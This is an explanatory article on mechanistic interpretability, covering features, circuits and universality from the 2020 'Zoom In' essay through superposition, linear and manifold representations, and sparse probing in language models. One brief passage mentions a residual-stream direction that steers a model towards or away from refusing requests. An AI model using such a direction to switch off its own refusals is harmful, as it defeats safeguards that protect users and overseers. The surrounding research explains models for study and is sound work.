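# Features, circuits and universality: the three areas of study in mechanistic interpretability

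## The three questions and where they come from

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the computation inside a neural network to try to explain how the network produces its outputs. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. An automatic training process sets the constants in these operations, called weights, so the people who build a network choose how it learns but do not write the computation it performs. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the machine instructions, and the researcher has to work out from them why the network behaves as it does.

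Researchers commonly divide the field into three areas. Those who study features ask what a network represents, for instance whether some part of it responds to French text or to dogs. Those who study circuits ask how the network computes with what it represents, and those who study universality ask whether the features and circuits found in one network also appear in other networks and other tasks. The division goes back to a 2020 essay about image classifiers, and researchers had to broaden some of its terms when the field moved on to language models.

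### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In* (2020) takes its title from an episode in the history of science, when microscopes made cells visible and gave biology a new object of study. Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues, all then at the AI company OpenAI, wondered whether closely inspecting single neurons could do something similar for deep learning. Most interpretability work at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, but they were willing to spend thousands of hours studying the parts. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. Distill, the online journal that published the essay and a series of follow-ups, described that number as large but still manageable for a group effort.

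A neuron in such a network adds up the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight, and replaces a negative total with zero. The number that results for a given image is the neuron's activation, and when it is high, researchers say that the neuron fires. The essay makes three claims about networks of this kind:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case.
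2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network: a set of features together with the weighted connections between them.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

The essay adds that researchers can rigorously study and understand features and circuits. This addition matters because the essay's glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which any neuron satisfies trivially. Sceptics dispute whether typical features are *meaningful*, that is, whether they respond to a property one can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues did not present the claims as wholly new. Earlier researchers had already proposed meaningful features and discussed universality under the name "convergent learning".

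The list is modelled on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839: that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things; that it exists both as a distinct entity and as a building block of organisms; and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third was, in the essay's words, "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues mentioned the error on purpose, because they saw value in stating a belief strongly even if it might turn out to be false. Universality is third on their list, as Schwann's mistake was on his, and it is the claim for which they had the least evidence.

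All three claims were meant to be both empirical and normative, describing what neural networks are like and advising how to study them. Suppose that somebody finds a representation in a network that no direction captures. This would count against the empirical claim that features correspond to directions, but searching for directions might still be the most productive way to do research. Much later disagreement in the field is easier to follow once it is clear which reading a critic has in mind.

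The normative reading reflects Olah and colleagues' view that interpretability resembled what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described as a discipline without a paradigm. Researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge a result. Some wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues recommended following natural science and making falsifiable claims about networks. It is hard to say anything both precise and true about a whole network's behaviour, but claims about a small circuit are easier to test, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. Olah and colleagues conceded that claims about small circuits cover very little of what the network does.

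### Curve detectors

The essay uses one family of neurons in InceptionV1, called curve detectors, as an example for all three claims. These neurons sit in an early layer and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each one responds to curves in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They fire slightly more when short perpendicular lines run along the curve, and when the colours on its two sides differ. Many other neurons use curves to detect something else, such as a spiral or an S-shape, and Olah and colleagues do not count those as curve detectors.

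The choice of example was related to the dispute over whether networks learn meaningful features. Some researchers thought the existence of meaningful neurons was almost too obvious to discuss. Others believed that networks rely mainly on texture and local patterns, and that people who reported an "eye neuron" had misread it. According to *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article in the same series, curves make a good test because they are only a modest step beyond the edge-detecting filters that nearly everyone agrees form in a network's first layer, and because artificial curves are easy to generate.

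Do these neurons really detect curves? The essay offers seven arguments, none of which is specific to curves:

1. Feature visualisation: an optimisation procedure alters an image so as to make the neuron fire, and the result reliably shows curves. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so the link is causal.
2. Dataset examples: in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the images that make the neuron fire strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Images that make it fire moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle.
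3. Synthetic examples: researchers draw curves with varying orientation, curvature and background. The neuron fires only near its own orientation, and straight lines or sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
4. Joint tuning: when researchers rotate an image that excites one curve detector, its activation gradually falls and the detector for the next orientation begins to fire.
5. Implementation: the weights that feed the neuron form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves.
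6. Use: the later neurons that draw on curve detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.
7. Reimplementation by hand: a researcher who has understood the procedure can set all the weights manually, and the handmade neurons behave much like the originals.

The arguments are valuable mostly because they do not all have the same weaknesses. Photographs show how a neuron responds to realistic input and can reveal a second kind of stimulus that makes it fire, but a photograph full of curves also contains many other things, any of which might be the cause. Feature visualisation removes that doubt, but the images it produces are unrealistic. The arguments from implementation, use and reimplementation rest on the network's wiring, so they do not depend on the choice of test images. Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause these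 neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to curves in its own orientation, and that any other cause is rare or weak, though they did not claim to have excluded every other stimulus. In the same network they also found neurons that fail such tests, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

The question about circuits is how the network computes what its neurons represent, and the essay addresses it by examining the weights. Curve detectors receive most of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors earlier in the network. The connection between an earlier and a later neuron is a 5×5 grid of weights, which the network applies at every position of the image. When the earlier neuron fires at a point on the grid, it excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

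In the grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a full curve detector with the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around them are slightly negative or close to zero. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for a small piece of curve running in the right direction at each point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the full detector's activation. For a full detector with another orientation, the whole pattern of weights rotates to match, a kind of symmetry that the essay calls equivariance.

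This account makes two simplifications. The grids come from multiplying the weights of two successive steps in the network, which ignores one point where the network sets negative values to zero. The essay also leaves aside a long tail of smaller connections whose role was unknown. Building the weights by hand tests how much those omissions matter, because a reconstruction that lacked something essential would behave differently from the original. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) took up this test by reverse engineering the algorithm and using its core ideas to build an artificial version from scratch.

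The essay also describes a more elaborate circuit in InceptionV1, which spans four layers and detects dog heads. One pathway responds to heads facing left and a mirrored pathway to heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. At the end, both feed neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Training could have produced something cruder, such as a neuron that fires for any jumble of snout, eyes and fur, and the essay expresses some surprise that it did not.

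The third area is universality. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found high-low frequency detectors in all four, which respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth texture on the other. Some low-level features also appeared in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet, and in plain networks that the researchers trained from scratch.

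They called this evidence "anecdotal". A proper demonstration would take several well-understood features and show that the same features form in many models. Showing that two neurons in two models fire on the same images is not enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would also agree on most photographs. Extending the claim to circuits would also require finding the corresponding features over several layers of each model and comparing the weights between them. The essay did none of this systematically, and its examples were all low-level features, for which agreement is least surprising. Later articles in the series went somewhat further. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), they found that at least some families of well-understood neurons recur across architectures and that the same circuits appear to implement them.

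### Why universality decides what kind of research makes sense

If networks contained no meaningful features, or if the connections between features made no sense, this kind of research would have nothing to find. Olah and colleagues thought that research on circuits could continue even if universality were false, but that it would have to become a different kind of project.

The argument is again an analogy with biology. If every species had cells with a completely different set of organelles and proteins, biologists would hardly bother with a general science of cells, and would study the cells of a few species that mattered to them for some other reason. Similarly, anatomists would probably stick to humans and a couple of domestic animals if every animal had an unrelated anatomy.

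If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers can describe a feature once, add it to a "periodic table of visual features", and recognise it in every new model. If universality is mostly false, they have to pick a handful of models of particular importance to society, study each from the beginning, and hope that these models stop changing every year. The essay also allows for intermediate cases, where only some lessons carry over from one model to another.

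Universality matters because a detailed description of a model can take thousands of hours, which is hard to justify unless the description also holds for later models. It matters especially for language models, because so much of the detailed work on them uses toy models or small ones. If the findings are universal, we can learn something from them about the large models that people actually use. Otherwise, someone has to repeat the work for each model and each task. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* observes that researchers studying attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, often assume some universality without saying so.

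### From three claims to three areas of study

The essay made claims without proposing a way to divide the research field. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) later surveyed the work on language models and, following the essay, sorted it into three areas, each with its own question: the study of features, of circuits and of their universality.

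Researchers who study features ask what information a model's activations encode. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that the activations encode and humans can interpret. Given the word "dog", a model might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers who study circuits ask how the model extracts such features from the input, how those features interact, and how the model uses them to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers who study universality ask whether similar features and circuits exist in other language models or tasks.

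Treating the claims as areas of study lets a researcher work on features without believing that they are the fundamental unit of anything, or look for universality while expecting to find very little of it. The definition of a circuit also loosened. In the essay, a circuit's nodes were features. Rai and colleagues also accept circuits whose nodes are whole components of a model, such as attention heads, because many researchers on language models had been mapping these. Such a circuit can show which components a behaviour depends on without showing what features those components read and write.

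The areas also depend on one another. In Rai and colleagues' procedure for studying universality, researchers choose what to vary, carry out a feature or circuit study on every model or task in the comparison, and then compare the results. Any flaw in the method for finding features or circuits therefore affects the conclusion about universality. An apparent difference between two models may be real, or it may result from the method describing each model unreliably.

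Other papers soon repeated the scheme. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents the same three areas, credits them directly to the essay, and calls the degree of universality a crucial open problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) takes the three ideas from Rai and colleagues, then works mainly on features, in models that generate antibody protein sequences. The most recent large survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats features and circuits as foundational concepts but places universality among the field's unproven core hypotheses, which partly restores its original status as a claim.

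### Weak and strong universality

Two networks can be similar in one respect and different in another. The essay referred to universality in "the strongest sense" but didn't define grades of it. Later authors have distinguished two, which Barez and colleagues describe as weak and strong. *Weak universality* means that models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if they encode them in different internal representations. *Strong universality* means that the internal representations also converge towards a shared form.

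*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examines small networks that learned to combine two elements of a mathematical group into a third, as when two rotations of a square add up to another rotation. Every network in the study used a variant of one algorithm, which works by turning the elements of the group into matrices. A group usually allows several sets of such matrices, and networks with the same architecture could learn different sets, or learn the same ones in a different order. The paper takes the shared algorithm as evidence for weak universality and the differences in what the networks learned as evidence against strong universality.

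It also complicates the choice that the essay offered. The networks differed in which matrices they learned, but all the matrices came from a set that the mathematics of the group determines in advance. A periodic table could list that set even though no single network contains all of it. The paper expresses the hope that a similar set exists for real tasks, where nobody knows its members beforehand.

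Some definitions of the strong form are stricter than others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines it as the hypothesis that the *same* core features and circuits will arise in *all* networks that learn similar tasks from similar data by similar techniques. If we read this literally, a single clear exception refutes it. Barez and colleagues define the strong form as convergence towards a shared form, which can be partial and can depend on a model's size, architecture and training data. They regard the weak form as better supported, and they classify the recurring features in the 2020 essay under it.

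Studies of universality also differ in what they compare. *Towards Universality* (2024) separates representational universality, which concerns what networks encode, from circuit universality, which concerns how they compute. A study can also compare either models or tasks. To compare models, researchers hold the task fixed and vary the architecture, the size, the training data or just the random numbers from which training starts. To compare tasks, they can keep a single model and test whether the same component does the same job when the task changes. Universality across models is little evidence of universality across tasks, and vice versa. For example, ten models might all solve a puzzle in the same way, using components that none of them uses for anything else. Rai and colleagues add that universality need not be all or nothing in either case, since experiments measure how far it holds.

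### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their anatomy differs from that of InceptionV1 in ways that matter for what counts as a feature or a circuit. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If hₗ stands for the stream at one token's position after layer l, then

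hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the output of the layer's attention heads and mₗ is the output of its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads read the stream as the previous layer left it. The MLP layer reads it after the model has added the attention output. If one applies the equation repeatedly, the stream at any depth turns out to be a plain sum of the initial token vector and everything that attention heads and MLP layers have added so far:

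hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₗ + mₗ)

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and keys and values from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the corresponding value gets in the head's output. In "The cat slept because it was tired", for example, a head could move information from the position of "cat" to the position of "it". Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and the model adds up their outputs.

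An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. If h′ is the stream after attention, the layer's output is m = W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where σ is the nonlinear function and the b terms are constants. People usually call the entries of the long middle vector the language model's neurons. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers have used for much of their circuit work, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads.

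After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, each token's logit is also approximately a sum, with one contribution from each head and each MLP layer. The sum is not exact because transformers also rescale the stream at several points, a step called layer normalisation that the equations above leave out.

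In the 2020 essay, an edge in a circuit joined two features in adjacent layers. In a transformer, the input to the MLP in layer 5 still contains what layer 2 added to the stream, so researchers count a connection between the two even though other layers lie between them. A component can in principle receive input from every earlier one, so there are more possible edges.

It also helps to distinguish weights from activations. The matrices in a transformer are weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every text. The residual stream, the outputs of heads and neurons, the logits, and the attention pattern (the share of attention a head gives to each position) are activations, which differ from one text to the next. In InceptionV1, a fixed grid of weights determines how strongly one neuron drives another, whereas in a transformer, how much information flows from one word to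 another depends on the sentence. This makes it harder to read an algorithm directly off the weights, as Olah and colleagues did for curves, and researchers who study language models rely much more on recording activations and changing them while the model runs.

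## What a feature is

Researchers have never settled on a definition of "feature", and the candidates disagree about what counts as one.

### Competing definitions

The 2020 essay defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which includes any rule that assigns one number to each input, whether or not people can describe what it responds to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this too broad, because it makes "cat", "car", "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" four features of equal standing, although the last two look like mixtures of the first two. Requiring that people understand a feature would exclude too much. AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist recognises at first, and it would be odd to deny that this is a feature.

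Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a third definition in mind, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in every sufficiently sophisticated vision model. If today's networks represent a property only in neurons that also respond to other things, the hope is that a larger network would give it a neuron of its own. Elhage and colleagues admitted that the definition was slightly circular and warned against committing to any definition too early. The word "reliably" also makes universality part of the definition. A property that only one network represented would not count as a feature, so researchers using this definition could hardly discover that features differ between networks.

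Later surveys have mostly gone back to defining features by whether humans can understand them. Rai and colleagues, for example, required features to be interpretable as well as encoded in the activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, also refer to human-interpretable properties, but they require more than encoding. If somebody throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Drawing on philosophical theories of representation, they set three conditions: the activation pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence the model's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and the model must be capable of getting the feature wrong.

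Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. They define a concept as a reusable unit of information, which may have no natural description in human language. They are not entirely consistent about this, since elsewhere in the survey they tie features to human-interpretable concepts.

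These definitions lead to different conclusions when the model uses a direction that no one can name, or when a researcher can name a property and read it from the activations but the model doesn't use it.

| Definition | In use, but nameless | Nameable and readable, but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar function of the input (Olah and colleagues) | A feature, though not a "meaningful" one | A feature |
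| Property that large networks reliably give a neuron (Elhage and colleagues) | A feature if large networks give it a neuron | A feature if large networks give it a neuron |
| Interpretable property that activations encode (Rai and colleagues) | Not a feature | A feature |
| Interpretable property that the model represents (Millière and Buckner) | Not a feature | Not a feature |
| Structure that predicts and affects a concept (Barez and colleagues) | A feature if it carries a reusable unit of information | Not a feature |

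The choice of definition affects what a researcher can claim. Suppose a team finds every nameable property in a layer, but half of the layer's activity remains unexplained. The team has found all the features under Rai and colleagues' definition, and something else accounts for the other half, but it may well have missed some features under Barez and colleagues' definition. Barez and colleagues add that most research looks for concepts people readily understand, and that concepts that are important in a model but fit no human category remain underexplored.

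### Why single neurons failed as the unit

Curves have their own neurons in InceptionV1, but some other neurons in the network respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic, and they defeat the simplest hope, that every feature would have its own neuron. Feature visualisation showed that one such neuron responds to the eyes and whiskers of a cat, to furry legs, and to the shiny fronts of cars, rather than to some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

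Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading a circuit from the weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can consider these one at a time. A weight might be strong because of just one of the 25, with the other 24 as side effects, but we can't tell which one from the weight alone.

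Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a single clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. An MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. Nothing singles out the coordinates of the residual stream in this way, so it does not make sense to look for single-meaning coordinates there. One could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and get a model that computes the same outputs, although each coordinate would now mean something different. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that MLP layers have a *privileged basis* and that the residual stream has none.

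InceptionV1 also contains a clue about why polysemantic neurons form. A neuron in one of its middle layers detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The earlier layer has already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing is not caused by an inability to tell cars and dogs apart. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons, and that a later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

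### Features as directions

If features do not line up with neurons, the next candidate is a direction. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, an activation vector h is approximately a sum with one term for each feature:

h ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present in the current input. The strengths can depend on the text in arbitrarily complicated ways, because the hypothesis only concerns how the activation depends on the strengths.

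Elhage and colleagues distinguish two properties that this picture combines. *Decomposability* means that one can describe a representation in terms of features whose meanings do not depend on one another's values. *Linearity* means that each feature has a direction and that the active features add up as in the formula.

A representation can be decomposable without being linear. In an appendix to their paper, Elhage and colleagues give an example of a network that compresses two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. It rounds the first number down to one decimal place and puts the second in the remaining digits, so 0.73 and 0.4 become 0.74. Both numbers can still be recovered, the first a little less precisely, and each keeps its own meaning, but neither corresponds to a direction. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks do this widely, though they found that even a crude version of the scheme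 stores two dense random numbers more accurately than a linear method.

Linearity alone is trivial, because any activation vector is the sum of its neurons' values, each multiplied by that neuron's axis, so we could always call the neurons the features. The formula is only informative about networks if we also require decomposability, meaning that we can understand each feature independently of the rest.

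One good reason to expect linear features is that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linear feature in a single step, whereas a nonlinear code would take several layers to decode. Word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, gave an early example of linear features. In a well-known though disputed result, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Barez and colleagues add that researchers have used linear methods to read many concepts from activations, and have changed models' behaviour by adding a single direction.

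The board game Othello provided a test that the hypothesis could have failed. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues studied a transformer that had learned to predict the next move in games of random legal moves. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. Only probes with a nonlinear layer succeeded, which seemed to count against linear features. Olah suggested that the model might be using a different set of features, which might be linear.

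Olah was right, as Neel Nanda explains in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. Because the model plays for both sides, it represents a square as holding "my colour" or "the opponent's colour", and a linear probe can read these features. Nanda then edited the model's representation of the board by changing the residual stream along the probe's directions, and the model played legal moves for the edited board. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, since Olah made his prediction when the known results pointed the other way. The episode also shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because whenever a linear probe fails, a defender can reply that the researchers looked for the wrong features.

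### More features than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A network can use such directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is now called superposition. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with its own also appears slightly active.

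For example, five features can be represented in a plane as arrows of length 1, at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. We read a feature by multiplying the activation vector by the feature's arrow, entry by entry, and adding up the products. For any two of these arrows, the result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for all other pairs.

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting a threshold of 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero, much as a neuron does, leaves only feature 1, with a value of 0.69. By symmetry, the same method works for each of the other four features. Two dimensions are therefore enough for five features, as long as only one is active at a time.

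If features 1 and 3 are both active, the readings become 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50, and only feature 2 passes the threshold. Both features that are present are missed, and one that is absent is detected. No other way of reading the activation would help, because the arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.62 along direction 2, which is the same activation that feature 2 alone would produce at strength 0.62. If two neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 are active together, both pass the threshold and no others do. Of the ten possible pairs, only the five neighbouring pairs are read correctly.

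Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features are active at the same time. If each of the five is active in half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in 81% of inputs. This falls to about 2% if each is active in 5% of inputs, and to about 0.1% if each is active in 1%. Features that are rarely active are called *sparse*. Many properties of text are plausibly sparse. For example, most sentences do not mention any given celebrity.

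Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements by itself. They generated artificial inputs from features that were each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress these features into fewer dimensions and then restore them:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, b is a set of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers also made some features more important than others by giving errors on them more weight during training.

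With two dimensions, the network stored more of the five features as they became sparser. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. In such pentagons, the network learned slightly negative constants in b, which act as the threshold does in the example above. Without the ReLU, a network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because the harm from interference always outweighed the benefit of storing another feature.

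In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was at least partly a quirk of their toy model. The basic results are more secure, since researchers at several other organisations reproduced them independently. Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can compute with features in superposition, at least for a simple function such as the absolute value.

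A network may be able to store fewer features than the exponential number of nearly perpendicular directions suggests. If every feature has the same fixed chance of being active, each added feature makes it more likely that several are active at once. In that case, a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, implies that the number of recoverable features in the toy model grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, with more features per dimension when the features are sparser.

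*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, but neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. For example, a layer could have two neurons and two features, with the first feature at 45° between the neurons' axes and the second at right angles to the first. Both neurons would respond to both features, yet the features would not interfere, and there would be no more features than dimensions.

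Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for all the features. They add that the sparse autoencoder, the main tool for separating superposed features, can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so its successes do not prove that superposition occurs.

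### Circles, onions and curved surfaces

The formula for linear features gives each feature one direction and one strength, but some properties don't fit this form well. If a model placed the days of the week in order along a single direction, Sunday would be farthest from Monday. If it gave the days seven unrelated directions, it would lose their order. A circle keeps the days in order and puts Sunday next to Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reported that language models represent weekdays and months as circles.

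A circle takes up two dimensions, but it makes more sense to treat it as one feature than to count each dimension separately. If Monday is at 0° and each following day is another 51.4° around the circle, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on the first axis. That value means little without the value on the second axis, so treating the two dimensions as separate features violates decomposability.

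In a note of July 2024, Olah replied that multi-dimensional features are still linear. On this reading, the hypothesis is about how features combine. A feature may occupy a plane instead of a line, as long as its contribution simply adds to those of the other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write this broader version as

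h = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + S₃f₃ + …

where fᵢ is a short vector with as many entries as feature i has dimensions, and Sᵢ is a matrix that places it in the activation space. For the weekdays, f has two entries, the coordinates of a point on the circle. If every feature has just one dimension, each f is a single number and the earlier formula returns.

Barez and colleagues list the work of Engels and colleagues among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, so they and Olah classify the same circles differently. Olah's reading is reasonable, but it weakens the hypothesis because the broader formula doesn't limit how many dimensions a feature can have. A single feature with as many dimensions as the layer would fit any activations. The formula also doesn't describe a feature's shape, so finding the right plane doesn't show that the weekdays form a circle in it.

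The broader formula does not cover a result by Csordás and colleagues (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and keep updating a single vector, to store a sequence and repeat it. Some of these networks used the same directions for all positions in the sequence and distinguished the positions by the size of each item's contribution, much as two numbers can be packed into 0.74. The researchers called these "onion" representations because the positions form layers of different magnitude. The representations are not linear, because the length of a vector no longer measures how strongly a feature is present. Training can therefore produce nonlinear codes, at least in small recurrent networks, but it remains unclear how common they are in large transformers.

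More recent work concerns features whose values form a curve or a curved surface, called a manifold. A circle is a simple example. In 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that models encode concepts as low-dimensional manifolds as well as directions. They listed several papers from that year as evidence that some representations are not well described as linear.

Manifolds also cause a practical problem for methods that look for single directions. When Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle, the autoencoders represented it with separate directions, each covering a short arc. The fit improved gradually as the number of directions rose from 4 to 8 to 24. Someone who saw only the list of 24 directions might count 24 features, although the circle is a single feature.

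Such a method could also use most of its capacity on common manifolds and fail to learn rarer features. In one simulation, the most frequent feature was a manifold, and using more directions to represent it kept bringing small gains. An autoencoder with 100 million directions discovered only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real models. In their experiments, autoencoders stopped dividing up the manifold early on when its points also varied in their distance from the centre, and real features may well have that shape.

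### What remains of the fundamental unit

The 2020 essay claimed that features are the fundamental unit and that they correspond to directions. The claim about directions now holds only in part. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, in which they are the best representation of some concepts. The evidence supports the weak version, and Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

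The first half depends more on decomposability than on directions. Elhage and colleagues consider decomposability the most important of the properties they list, because it lets people reason about a model without holding all of it in their heads. A model made of circles and curved surfaces would still be decomposable if people could understand each one separately.

Different researchers should also be able to identify a unit and agree on it, but whether they can is less certain. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Other layers and components may also contain structures that affect refusal, and nobody has shown how many.

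*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a more radical objection. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, features may sometimes emerge from the dynamics of a model's circuits rather than exist as objects that the model explicitly represents. If so, researchers would have to understand some circuits before they could say what the features are, which is the reverse of the order the essay proposed.

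The claim that features are directions has held up better as research advice. Researchers can easily measure directions, and can strengthen or weaken them to see how the model's behavior changes. Most methods for finding features therefore still search for directions, even in models where some features are probably not directions.

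## How features are found and tested in language models

Researchers look for features in two ways. In what Rai and colleagues call a *targeted* study, they choose a property first and test whether a given activation encodes it. For example, to learn whether a language model represents the fact that a text is in French, they can run the model on texts in French and other languages and check whether the activations differ systematically. In an *open-ended* study, they start from the activation and try to list everything it encodes.

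A targeted study is easier to check because the researchers already know the correct labels, such as which texts are French. But it can only find properties that somebody thought to look for, and a model may well use others. An open-ended study can find unexpected properties, but nobody has a list of correct answers to check the results against, and much of the dispute about open-ended methods stems from this.

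### Probing for a known feature

The usual tool for a targeted study is a probe, the kind of small classifier that researchers used to read the Othello board. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained *sparse* probes, which may draw on at most k neurons. They searched for more than 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For French text, they proceeded roughly as follows:

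1. They took passages in many languages from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and labelled each one as French or not French.
2. They ran the model on every passage and recorded the neurons of one MLP layer. Averaging over the tokens gave one number per neuron for each passage.
3. They kept the neurons whose averages differed most between French and other passages, and trained a classifier on them. They then dropped the neurons with the smallest coefficients and retrained, over and over, until only k neurons were left.
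4. They tested the classifier on passages that it had not seen in training.
5. They repeated all this for other layers and models, with values of k from 256 down to 1.

They scored each probe by its F1 score, which combines two quantities:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TP is the number of French passages the probe flags, FP the number of other passages it flags, and FN the number of French passages it misses. If the test set has 1,000 passages, 100 of them French, and the probe flags 110 passages, 90 of them French, then precision is 0.82, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.86. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a probe that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time.

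Precision and recall are also informative separately. A neuron with high recall and low precision may respond to something broader than French, or to several unrelated things. One with high precision and low recall may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns.

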